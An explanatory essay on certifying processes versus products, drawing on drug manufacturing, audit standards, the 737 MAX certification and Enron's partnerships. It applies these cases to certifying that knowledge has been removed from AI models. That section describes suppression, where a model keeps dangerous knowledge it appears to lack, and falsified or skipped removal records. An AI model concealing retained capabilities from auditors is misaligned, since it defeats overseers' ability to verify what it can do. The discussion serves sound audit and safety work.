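# When certified processes hid defective products, and what that means for certifying knowledge removal from AI models

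## What does it mean to certify a process instead of a product?

Certification is a formal statement by an independent party that something meets stated requirements. The International Accreditation Forum, an association of the bodies that oversee certifiers, defines it in *What is certification?* (2021) as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons", a definition taken from the standard ISO/IEC 17000. The later edition of that standard, which the European data project Gaia-X reproduces in *Attestation*, defines an attestation as a statement that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. An attestation does not by itself carry a legal guarantee. When a maker issues the statement about its own product, it is properly called a "declaration".

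A certifier can judge whether a product is sound by examining the product or by examining how it was made. Most certifiers do some of both, and in fields such as medicines and aviation they rely heavily on examining the process. This approach has sometimes failed badly. Regulators, auditors and other certifiers approved the Boeing 737 MAX, the accounts of Enron and Wirecard, some generic drugs and the breast implants of the French company PIP on the basis of documents that satisfied them, but the products were defective. Anyone who wants assurance that a developer has removed dangerous or private knowledge from an AI model now faces the same choice, because the main evidence may be the developer's own record of how it did so.

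An inspector can check a packet of painkillers by dissolving some of the tablets and measuring the active ingredient. This gives *product evidence*, which means results from examining or testing the finished product itself. The inspector can also read the factory's papers, including the recipe, the mixing log, the supervisor's approval and the laboratory's report on the batch. These are *process evidence*, which means records of how a product was designed, made or checked. The laboratory report is process evidence even though it concerns the tablets, because the inspector sees only what the factory wrote about its own test. A *spot-check* is a product test on a sample that the certifier chooses and the maker cannot predict, such as tablets taken without warning from a pharmacy shelf.

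### Why certifiers accept process evidence

Some tests destroy the product, so a manufacturer can run them only on a sample. *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its rules for drug factories, gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million so that most of the batch can go to patients.

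A sample of 100 tablets is likely to miss a rare defect. Suppose one tablet in a thousand is bad, which makes 2,000 bad tablets in the batch. The chance that 100 tablets drawn at random include none of them is 0.999^100, or about 90%. For a 95% chance of catching even one, the tester would have to destroy about 3,000 tablets.

For very rare failures the numbers become absurd. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA worked through the case of flight-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose the software may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is

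μ = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

With n copies running in parallel, the expected wait for the first failure is μ/n. That is about 114,000 years for ten copies and still 114 years for 10,000. A single failure would also be a very poor basis for an estimate.

If nobody can measure such a failure rate by testing, that is a reason to examine the process, as is usually argued, but it also means nobody can confirm by testing that an approved process achieves the rate. Butler and Finelli examine statistical models that extrapolate from bugs already fixed, and designs that run several independently written programs at once, and conclude that neither makes the measurement feasible.

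A simpler reason to certify the process is that testing the product can be expensive. Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant systems cost so much that a tester can rarely run more than ten of them. The FDA's 1987 guideline on process validation, which the agency has since replaced, mentions an infant warmer that failed because of a bad weld. Inspectors had looked at the weld and seen nothing wrong, and only destructive testing or costly equipment would have exposed the defect.

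Like the weld, a company's accounts can have properties that nobody can see in the finished product. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. In *AS 2301*, its standard on responding to risk, it acknowledges that direct tests of the figures may not be enough when a company starts, records and processes its transactions only in electronic form. The auditor then depends on the company's controls over that data. The PCAOB adds that if those controls work badly, improper entries and alterations are more likely to go unnoticed. The auditor therefore has to rely most on the controls where their failure would do the most damage.

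Another attraction of certifying a process is that a sound process also covers batches the factory has yet to make, while a test covers only the items tested. The FDA expressed the general idea in a guideline, writing that "quality cannot be inspected or tested into the finished product". Taken alone, the phrase is stronger than the agency's position, since in the same guideline the FDA gave end-product testing a major role in almost all cases and described the two approaches as compatible.

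Evidence about a process does not settle whether the product is sound, or vice versa. Under US law, a drug counts as "adulterated" if its maker broke the manufacturing rules, but the FDA points out that there may be nothing wrong with the drug itself. Conversely, the PCAOB does not let auditors conclude that a company's controls work merely because they found no errors in its figures.

### Three questions and three ways to fail

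A certifier who relies on process evidence has to determine whether the records are true, whether people followed the process, and whether the process works when they follow it. Each question corresponds to a different kind of failure.

If the documents describe something that did not happen, the failure is a *false record*, as when a factory writes down a purity result for tablets that nobody tested. Under the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, auditors should generally give more weight to a knowledgeable independent source than to the company's internal sources, and more to evidence they obtain directly than to evidence they obtain indirectly. But the PCAOB does not expect them to be experts in document authentication. They must do further work if something suggests that a document is not authentic, but this does little to catch a convincing forgery. When auditors use the company's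 own data, they must test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over it. If they test the controls, they are relying on another process to resolve a doubt about records, and some of the evidence about that process may also be records.

The second failure is *process not followed*, in which a sound procedure exists on paper but people skip it or treat it as a formality. The factory's manual requires workers to clean the mixer between batches, but on busy nights they don't. Auditors call the relevant property "operating effectiveness", and the PCAOB ranks the ways of testing it by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking the staff, watching them work, inspecting the documents, and having the auditor independently perform the control again. Asking the staff is never sufficient alone. The PCAOB also acknowledges that watching covers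 only the moment of observation, and that people may work differently when someone is looking.

An *ineffective process* is one that yields a defective product even though people follow it as written. The FDA's 1987 guideline gives an example. A firm used purified water in a skin medicine and relied on an indicator on the purifying equipment to show when the equipment needed regeneration and cleaning. The indicator measured the water's electrical conductivity, but bacteria can build up in such equipment without a conductivity meter detecting them. The medicine turned out to contain a harmful microorganism, which even a perfect log of the readings would not have revealed.

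To guard against this, the FDA asked manufacturers to validate their processes, which meant documenting evidence that each process would consistently make a product that met its specification. Manufacturers were to run the process repeatedly, including under the permitted conditions most likely to make it fail. For one method of sterilising medical devices, an industry guideline that the FDA cited called for at least three successful runs. Validation therefore includes product tests. Even accurate and complete records of compliance cannot show that a process works unless someone has tested what it produced.

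Real failures can combine these types. A worker who skips the cleaning but signs the cleaning log has both failed to follow the process and falsified a record. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Tamper-proof logs and surprise visits make it harder to invent results or skip steps, but they don't correct a procedure that was wrong from the start.

### Delegated certification, control reliance and direct checks

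In *delegated certification*, a regulator lets the maker's own employees make some of the findings that a certificate rests on. US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private persons, and the agency explains in *Delegated Organizations* that it may authorise an aircraft manufacturer to approve design changes in its own products. A team of FAA engineers and inspectors oversees the arrangement, which played a part in the certification of the 737 MAX. The federal government was using private persons for such work by 1927, according to the 2005 FAA rule that set up the present programme. The FAA delegates largely to add capacity. When it extended delegation to the certification of airmen, it cited a growing workload in its *General ACODA Briefing*.

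An auditor who trusts a company's process practices *control reliance*, which means doing less direct checking of the figures because the auditor judges the company's internal controls to be sound. For example, if two managers must approve every payment, and the auditor finds that they really do, the auditor may examine fewer payments. The PCAOB says in *AS 2201*, its standard on auditing internal controls, that good evidence of low control risk ordinarily permits this reduction. For significant risks, which include every risk of fraud, the PCAOB still requires auditors to test the details of the figures.

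A *direct check* examines the product itself through a route that the certified party does not control. The standard example is an auditor asking a company's bank whether the money is there. Under PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, the auditor selects the items to confirm, sends the request directly to the bank and receives the reply directly from it. If the bank replies to the company instead, the auditor must ask the bank to resend the reply to the auditor. The auditor can also view the account on the bank's secure website. The rules focus on the route because a reply is weak evidence if the company could have written it.

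### Removing knowledge from an AI model

A language model is a computer program that generates text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, typically including web pages, books, articles and computer code. They repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make it better at predicting the next piece of text. What the model learns about chemistry or a particular person is spread across those numbers, so there is no entry for a given web page that a developer could look up and delete.

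*Knowledge removal* means producing a model that lacks specified knowledge, and there are two main ways to do it. In *data filtering*, the developer removes documents on a chosen subject, such as papers on how to grow dangerous pathogens, before training begins. In *unlearning*, the developer changes a trained model to remove specified knowledge or the influence of specified data.

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of ways to verify unlearning, distinguish an exact form from an approximate one. Write A for the training procedure and D_r for the data that remains after deletion. Training involves chance, so A(D_r) stands for a whole distribution of models that the procedure might produce. Unlearning is exact if the altered model w′ satisfies

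w′ ~ A(D_r),

meaning that it follows the same distribution as a model trained from scratch without the deleted data. The straightforward way to achieve this is to retrain from scratch, which is expensive. Approximate methods settle for a model whose parameters are close to those of a retrained one, or merely one that behaves similarly on questions related to the deleted data. The exact standard refers to a procedure, and it would be hard to establish from one finished model alone that the model meets it. The behavioural version is easier to test, but two models can behave alike on the chosen questions while their parameters differ.

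That gap allows for *suppression*, in which a model no longer shows the knowledge but still holds it in recoverable form. If a developer trained a model to decline every question about nerve agents, the refusals would not reveal whether the chemistry was gone. A tester can look for suppression with a *relearning test*, which involves briefly training the model further and observing whether the knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch. Some removal methods do poorly on this test.

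A regulator might want a certificate of removal if they worry that a model could help someone build a weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, lists the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the misuses that auditors should consider. The regulator cares about what the model can do, regardless of who wrote the documents it learned from. A person whose data a company must delete might also want a certificate, but their concern is with particular records. European data protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten", and Xue and colleagues use the example of a face-recognition system, where erasing the stored photographs does not remove their influence on the trained model. The person may object to that influence even if the model never repeats the records.

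Outsiders cannot easily look inside these models. Most run on the provider's own servers, and outsiders see only the answers. The developer can easily supply evidence about the process, such as a filtering plan, a log of deleted documents and a signed statement. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the lowest, the auditor works with written representations and "attestations about training processes", and also runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities. The next level adds samples of training logs and parts of the training data.

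All three failures can also occur when developers try to remove knowledge from AI models. A developer could falsify the record by logging a filtering run that never took place. Engineers could fail to follow the process by filtering the web pages but forgetting the scientific papers, which their written plan included. Or they could filter everything the plan required and document it accurately and completely, and the model could still hold the knowledge, perhaps because it learned the subject piecemeal from documents that the filter was never designed to catch.

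## How was the 737 MAX certified as safe?

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the fourth generation of a passenger jet first certified in 1967, on 8 March 2017. Airlines began flying it that May, and within two years two of the planes had crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software kept pushing the nose down because a single sensor was giving a false reading. Before certification, Boeing had considered what would happen if this software activated when it shouldn't, and had given the hazard the second-lowest of four severity grades. The FAA accepted that grade.

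### What MCAS did

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, later reviewed Boeing's assessment of it in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). According to that report, the MAX needed MCAS because its engines were larger than the previous generation's. Boeing found during early design that these engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, and if it gets too large, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS to bring the nose down automatically.

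MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the plane's nose down. It did so only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that varied with speed. Once the angle fell, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. With a sensor stuck on a high reading, this cycle could continue indefinitely.

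Boeing first designed MCAS for an extreme manoeuvre, the high-speed windup turn, in which the pilot keeps tightening the turn. In March 2016, two months after the MAX's first test flight, Boeing revised it to act at low speeds as well, to improve the plane's handling near a stall. The revision gave MCAS far more power to push the nose down and allowed it to activate in normal flight conditions. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, led the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA set up to review the certification. In his letter introducing its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), he described a change "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

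The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the sides of the fuselage, but MCAS took its reading from only one of them, so a single bad vane was enough to trigger MCAS. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020) reports that MCAS used one sensor because Boeing's safety analysis had not rated the system's risks as catastrophic.

### How Boeing graded the hazard

Under FAA guidance, a manufacturer lists the ways a system could fail and grades each by its consequences as "minor", "major", "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The grade determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, crew procedures and crew training. Boeing graded an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. Boeing used "major" to mean a remote possibility that might reduce the crew's control of the plane, remove some of its backup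 systems or add to the crew's workload.

Boeing based the grade partly on trials in an engineering simulator. Testers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have, and pilots responded. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the control column getting heavier and watch the nose drop.

A real sensor failure would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Boeing told the NTSB that it was examining how pilots respond to an MCAS activation regardless of the cause, so it had not simulated a false sensor reading or the alarms that come with one.

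The grade also depended on several assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the forces on the column.
- If the movement continued, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the memorised procedure for it, which includes flipping two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim.

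Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). But a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the condition as "catastrophic".

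In 2016, after the redesign, Boeing's own analysts also arrived at the figure of ten seconds. Their revised hazard assessment concluded that the event would be catastrophic if the pilot took longer than that to respond, because the pilot would be unable to regain control. Boeing nevertheless kept the four-second assumption and the grade of "major". *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, a Seattle Times story published in The Columbian, describes the revised assessment. The story covers a June 2020 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation (DOT), which oversees the FAA.

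A professional test pilot had responded more slowly than the grade allowed. One slow response by one pilot is little evidence of how often airline crews would be that slow, so the obvious next step would have been to run more trials, with ordinary airline pilots and the full set of alarms. In 2016, Boeing had pilots evaluate the more powerful MCAS in a motion simulator and concluded that the grade did not need to change.

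Boeing's mistaken assumption that pilots would respond quickly also justified a design that could slow their response. The assumption kept the hazard grade at "major", which made a single sensor acceptable. With a single sensor, one fault could both activate MCAS and trigger the alarms most likely to delay the pilots.

### What the FAA knew

Boeing applied for certification in June 2012. According to The Columbian, minutes of an internal June 2013 meeting show that Boeing officials decided to present MCAS as a modification of an existing system. They wanted to avoid prompting the FAA to require more pilot training. Southwest Airlines, a key customer, wanted its 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator sessions, which cost airlines money. In its earliest meetings with the FAA, Boeing described MCAS in little detail.

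The description mattered because the FAA relies on the manufacturer to identify which changes in a new version of an old aircraft are significant. Its Changed Product Rule requires the manufacturer to reassess only the parts that have changed and the parts that the changes affect. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, quotes the inspector general's finding that Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant and that the FAA therefore did not focus on it.

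Only some people at the FAA knew about the 2016 redesign. The agency's test pilots knew because they were flying the plane. Boeing mentioned the change in briefings to other FAA staff, but played down its importance. The FAA engineer who reviewed the system safety assessment did not know that MCAS had become more powerful when he recommended handing oversight of the system to Boeing. The FAA official who agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual did not know either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that, because of that removal, the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of MCAS.

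Boeing did not give the FAA its formal safety assessments of MCAS until November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into the programme and months before the FAA certified the aircraft. FAA managers told the inspector general that "it isn't unusual" for such assessments to come late.

Boeing did not give the FAA the revised hazard assessment with the ten-second finding. It also withheld an analysis in which it had identified a failed angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but accepted the risk as extremely remote. Boeing considered that analysis an internal document, and the FAA was not required to review it.

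The documents the FAA did receive were hard to use. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents to reflect the changes in MCAS, and that none of the documents it submitted evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The FAA did not study MCAS in detail itself until January 2019, after the first crash. Several of its certification engineers said this was the first time they had seen a full picture of how MCAS worked. According to Gates, the study concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment.

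### How much the FAA delegated

The FAA divides a certification project into plans, each covering part of the work of showing that the aircraft meets the rules. It can keep the final approval of a plan or delegate it to a unit of Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf. According to the inspector general's 2020 report, the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 plans (32%) in late 2013, 79 of 91 (87%) three years later, and all 91 by March 2017. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the inspector general's 2021 audit also gives the 87% figure. The FAA delegated the plan that included MCAS to Boeing's unit in September 2016, six months after the redesign.

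Boeing's unit had about 1,500 employees. The FAA office that oversaw it had 47, of whom 25 were engineers and technical project managers, and they also had to do their own certification work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some FAA engineers had limited experience with key technical aspects of the MAX. It also heard of signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees making findings for the FAA. The inspector general cited documented cases in which Boeing managers had pressed for a finding of compliance without leaving enough time for a review.

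The panel did not think that a high share of delegation was unsafe in itself. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the FAA's stated aim is to hand over routine tasks so that its own staff can concentrate on new technology and critical safety issues. This works only if the agency can tell which tasks are routine. MCAS was new and critical to safety, but Boeing's description made it seem routine, and the FAA delegated it on that basis.

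### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The left angle-of-attack sensor had read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed the nose back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes. The pilots countered nearly every push, but they did not fully counter the last few.

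A different crew had flown the same plane with the same fault on its previous flight. They noticed that the plane was trimming itself nose-down, used the cutout switches and landed safely. But they let MCAS activate several times first, and the captain turned the electric trim back on once before switching it off for good. The flight therefore seems to support only partly Boeing's assumption that pilots could handle the failure.

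On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to describe the symptoms and tell pilots to follow the existing runaway-stabiliser procedure. It also estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) gives the estimate as 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times what the FAA considers acceptable. The agency expected about 15 crashes without a software fix. It concluded that Boeing had to redesign MCAS but let the planes keep flying in the meantime, again assuming that pilots would recognise the failure and follow the procedure.

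On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to counter it with the trim switches about 12 seconds after the push began. After a second push, the flight data are consistent with the crew having moved the cutout switches, the central step in the procedure. But the plane was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, someone apparently restored the electric trim. MCAS activated again, and the plane dived. All 157 people on board died.

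The NTSB found that the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions on either accident flight or on the earlier Lion Air flight. Slow first reactions were only part of the reason. Boeing had reasoned that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS stopped moving the stabiliser when the pilots intervened and started again five seconds later. Other alarms also suggested faults in the airspeed and altitude readings.

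Regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere grounded the MAX immediately. The FAA followed on 13 March 2019 and kept the plane grounded for 20 months, until it had approved new software and pilot training. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2022) lists the safety issues that the redesign had to address, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated activations and how far it could move the stabiliser.

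### Was the aircraft compliant?

Both Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argues that if a compliant plane could crash twice in less than five months, this was "clear evidence" that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so its findings are not bipartisan, although the inspector general's reports support much of its account of what Boeing did not tell the FAA.

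Boeing and the FAA followed the prescribed steps in certifying the 737 MAX. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) states that they "followed the established certification process". The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that they also followed the Changed Product Rule.

Following the certification process did not guarantee that the MAX met every requirement, and there are reasons to doubt that it did. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found Boeing's documentation so extensive and fragmented that it was difficult to assess whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance. It recommended that the FAA recheck the MAX against three rules, on automatic flight guidance, the flight manual and the demonstration of stalls. The NTSB also noted that the rules require manufacturers to consider the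 warnings a crew will receive. Boeing had left several out of its MCAS assessment, though the NTSB did not call this a breach.

The committee is justified in saying that the plane was certified as compliant and that it was unsafe. It is less clear whether the plane actually met every requirement. If it did not, some of the blame shifts from the rules to the people who checked the plane against them.

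"Fundamentally flawed" also seems too broad. Hart pointed out that over five years, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, and that only one airline passenger had died in the United States in more than ten years. His panel made the narrower criticism that the Changed Product Rule, which worked well for separate changes, did not adequately address how changes accumulate and interact, or how pilots cope with the result. Hart added that as systems become more complex, regulations are less likely to cover every scenario, so complying with all the regulations "does not necessarily ensure safety".

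### Concealment or a wrong assumption?

An engineer could have believed in good faith that pilots would respond quickly. Boeing told the NTSB that it had used the same assumptions for all its models, and the NTSB confirmed that they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. But a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already concluded in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory". To the extent that Boeing only applied the guidance, the process was ineffective.

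But Boeing did more than apply the guidance. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accused it of a "culture of concealment", though the evidence for this is mixed. The 2013 minutes show that Boeing shaped its description of MCAS to avoid extra training. They do not show that anyone at the meeting thought MCAS was dangerous, and it was much weaker then than it later became. The later redesign was not simply concealed, since the FAA's own test pilots knew about it. In August 2017, Boeing found that some MAX planes lacked a cockpit alert for a failed angle-of-attack sensor. It never formally notified the FAA or its customers, but it did include the finding in certification documents submitted two months later.

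The ten-second result is the hardest to explain as an honest mistake, because it contradicted the assumption behind the hazard grade. Boeing kept the assumption and did not pass on the result. Even so, perhaps nobody at Boeing connected all the facts. The committee found that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA, but the case never went to trial. In January 2021 Boeing settled the charge by agreeing to pay over $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021). The Justice Department later said that Boeing had breached the agreement, and a judge rejected a plea deal that followed. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the department's request. In 2022 a jury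 acquitted Mark Forkner of fraud. He was the chief technical pilot through whom Boeing had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual.

Boeing's public replies mostly avoided the charge. In response to the inspector general's 2021 audit, it said it had "cooperated fully and extensively" and had made significant changes to its safety practices. The FAA (2020) answered the House report by promising to work with the committee and pointing to improvements already under way. The DOT's general counsel, Steven Bradbury, was more direct, writing that certification "relies on receiving complete, candid information from manufacturers".

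More candour would have helped, but might not have been enough. By the end of November 2018, the FAA knew that one bad sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly, and it had estimated the risk to be far above its limit. It still judged that pilots could manage until the new software was ready.

### Certifying a design and certifying each plane

Everything so far concerns the design of the MAX. The FAA approves a design by issuing a *type certificate*, or an amended one if the design is a new version of an old one. It then reviews the manufacturer's factory and quality controls and issues a *production certificate*, which allows the manufacturer to build the aircraft. Each finished plane also needs its own *airworthiness certificate*, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is fit to fly. The FAA has delegated work on all three kinds of certificate to Boeing.

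A check on each finished plane would not have caught the problem with MCAS, because the software did what the approved design specified. In other cases, the design is sound but the manufacturer builds a plane that departs from it.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a 737-9 MAX, shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening for an unused emergency exit. Boeing had delivered the plane about two months earlier, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024). The NTSB reported in 2025 that workers had removed the plug during assembly and that nobody had recorded the removal. Someone had put it back without the bolts that hold it in place.

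Boeing's procedures required workers to make a record when they removed such a part, and that record would have prompted an inspection after they put it back. The workers did not follow these procedures, and because they skipped the record first, nothing alerted anyone to the other steps they skipped. An inspector reading the plane's file would have seen no sign of unfinished work, but would have found the defect by looking at the bolts, at least before the cabin lining covered them.

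### Reform and the return of authority

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened the FAA's control over it. The act makes it unlawful to interfere with employees who do certification work for the FAA, including by putting undue pressure on them or giving them conflicting duties. It requires manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks, and the FAA to update its guidance on how pilots interact with cockpit systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act also repealed two provisions of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation.

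Changing the law did not immediately settle doubts about the evidence. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported in December 2020 that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times during the MAX's recertification. Those tests concerned the assumption that had failed. In February 2021 the FAA imposed $5.4 million in penalties on Boeing for failing to meet its obligations under a 2015 settlement. Boeing paid another $1.2 million to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure on its certification staff.

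The 2020 act also set up an expert panel to review how manufacturers use their delegated powers. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The rules themselves have changed more slowly. The FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations in a 2021 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, which still lists two as open. One is to update the Changed Product Rule so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs, a gap that MCAS had passed through.

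In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes. It returned that authority in July 2026, so Boeing employees can again make the final finding that a finished plane matches its design. The FAA also certified the designs of the smallest MAX, the MAX 7, in August 2026 and the largest, the MAX 10, in October.

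## How did auditors approve the accounts of Enron and Wirecard?

The FAA let Boeing's own employees make many of the findings behind the 737 MAX's certificate. Company accounts are supposed to get a more independent check, from an outside accounting firm that examines them and publishes an opinion on whether they are fair. The company pays the firm, however, and researchers have tested the effects of this arrangement by experiment in other industries. Arthur Andersen gave favourable opinions on the accounts of Enron, the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, which went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. EY did the same for Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020 after €1.9 billion of its reported cash turned out to be missing.

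The two audits failed in different ways. Andersen had advised on the design of Enron's most damaging deals, so it knew how they worked, but it accepted the accounting anyway. EY accepted documents about money that was not in the accounts where Wirecard said it was.

### How Enron sold part of a power plant

Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran two investment partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did more than 20 deals with Enron between June 1999 and June 2001. He stood to gain personally when the partnerships did well at Enron's expense. A committee of Enron's board investigated the deals after they became public. Its members, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, describe one that concerned an unfinished power plant in Cuiabá, Brazil:

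1. In mid-1999 Enron owned 65% of the company building the plant. It wanted to sell part of its stake but had difficulty finding a buyer, partly because construction was going badly.
2. On 30 September, the last day of the quarter, LJM1 paid $11.3 million for a 13% stake and some preference shares in an Enron subsidiary. It also received the right to appoint a director.
3. Enron took the position that it no longer controlled the company building the plant. That allowed it to leave the company off its balance sheet and to record expected future profits on part of a contract to supply the plant with gas. It recorded $34 million of income in the third quarter and $31 million in the fourth.
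4. The project then ran into serious technical and environmental problems, which probably reduced the value of the stake sharply. In August 2001 Enron bought it back for $14.4 million.

A sale for $11.3 million had therefore added $65 million to Enron's reported income. The buy-back price gave LJM1 the highest return the contract allowed, although the contract did not guarantee any return.

An Enron employee said Fastow, her boss, had told her there was a clear understanding that Enron would buy the stake back if it found no other buyer. If so, LJM1 never took a real risk, and Enron should have kept the plant's owner on its balance sheet and should not have recorded the $65 million. Other witnesses gave more innocent explanations. The employee who negotiated the buy-back said Enron needed LJM1's seat on the plant company's board, because the remaining shareholder could block decisions by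 walking out. The committee could not establish which account was right.

An auditor who read only the contract would have found a genuine sale, but Enron's later conduct was stronger evidence and suggested otherwise. Enron sold seven assets to the partnerships in the second half of 1999 and bought back five, some within months. The partnerships made a profit every time, even when the asset appeared to have lost value.

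### The board's controls

Enron's directors knew that Fastow had a conflict of interest, but they approved the partnerships because they believed controls would protect the company. They kept adding controls until February 2001. Powers and colleagues later compared the main controls with what people at Enron had done.

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| The chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer approve every deal. | Both took a narrow view of the task. Neither had a procedure for identifying all the deals, and some buy-backs apparently never reached them. |
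| Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, approves every deal. | Many approval sheets lack his signature. He said he would sign if the other two officers had. |
| Nobody who reports to Fastow negotiates for Enron. | In at least 13 deals with LJM2, the people negotiating for Enron reported to him directly or indirectly. |
| Staff complete an approval sheet for every deal. | The investigators could not find some sheets, others lacked signatures, and some deals closed before the sheet was complete. |
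| The board's audit committee reviews the deals every year. | The reviews reportedly took 10 to 15 minutes. The first list of deals left out two of the ten, and the second left out the buy-backs. |
| The board's compensation committee reviews Fastow's earnings from the partnerships. | This apparently did not happen before October 2001, when newspapers had begun to report on his role. He had made at least $30 million. |

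Enron's approval sheets came with check marks already printed in the boxes for several controls, so an officer only had to sign. One question was whether any third party had advised Enron that the deal was unfair. Nobody was required to seek such advice, so officers could easily answer no.

At least one set of papers also seems to have given a false date. Enron wanted to reduce its holding in a trust called Yosemite before the end of 1999, to avoid having to disclose it. The legal documents dated the sale to LJM2 as 29 December, but it appears to have taken place on 28 February 2000.

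Some of the paperwork contained accurate warnings. In March 2000 Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, at first refused to sign the form for buying back a gas-pipeline business from LJM2. He wrote on it that nobody had done the calculations to show that the investment made sense. The audit committee never saw notes like this. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that the audit committee's members never asked for any approval sheets, although most were only a few pages long. For the first annual review, they received one page that described each deal in ten words or fewer.

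That month McMahon also complained to Skilling that he was under pressure to agree to deals he thought were bad for Enron. Skilling remembered only a conversation about McMahon's pay. McMahon soon moved to another job in the company, and neither man told the board about the complaint.

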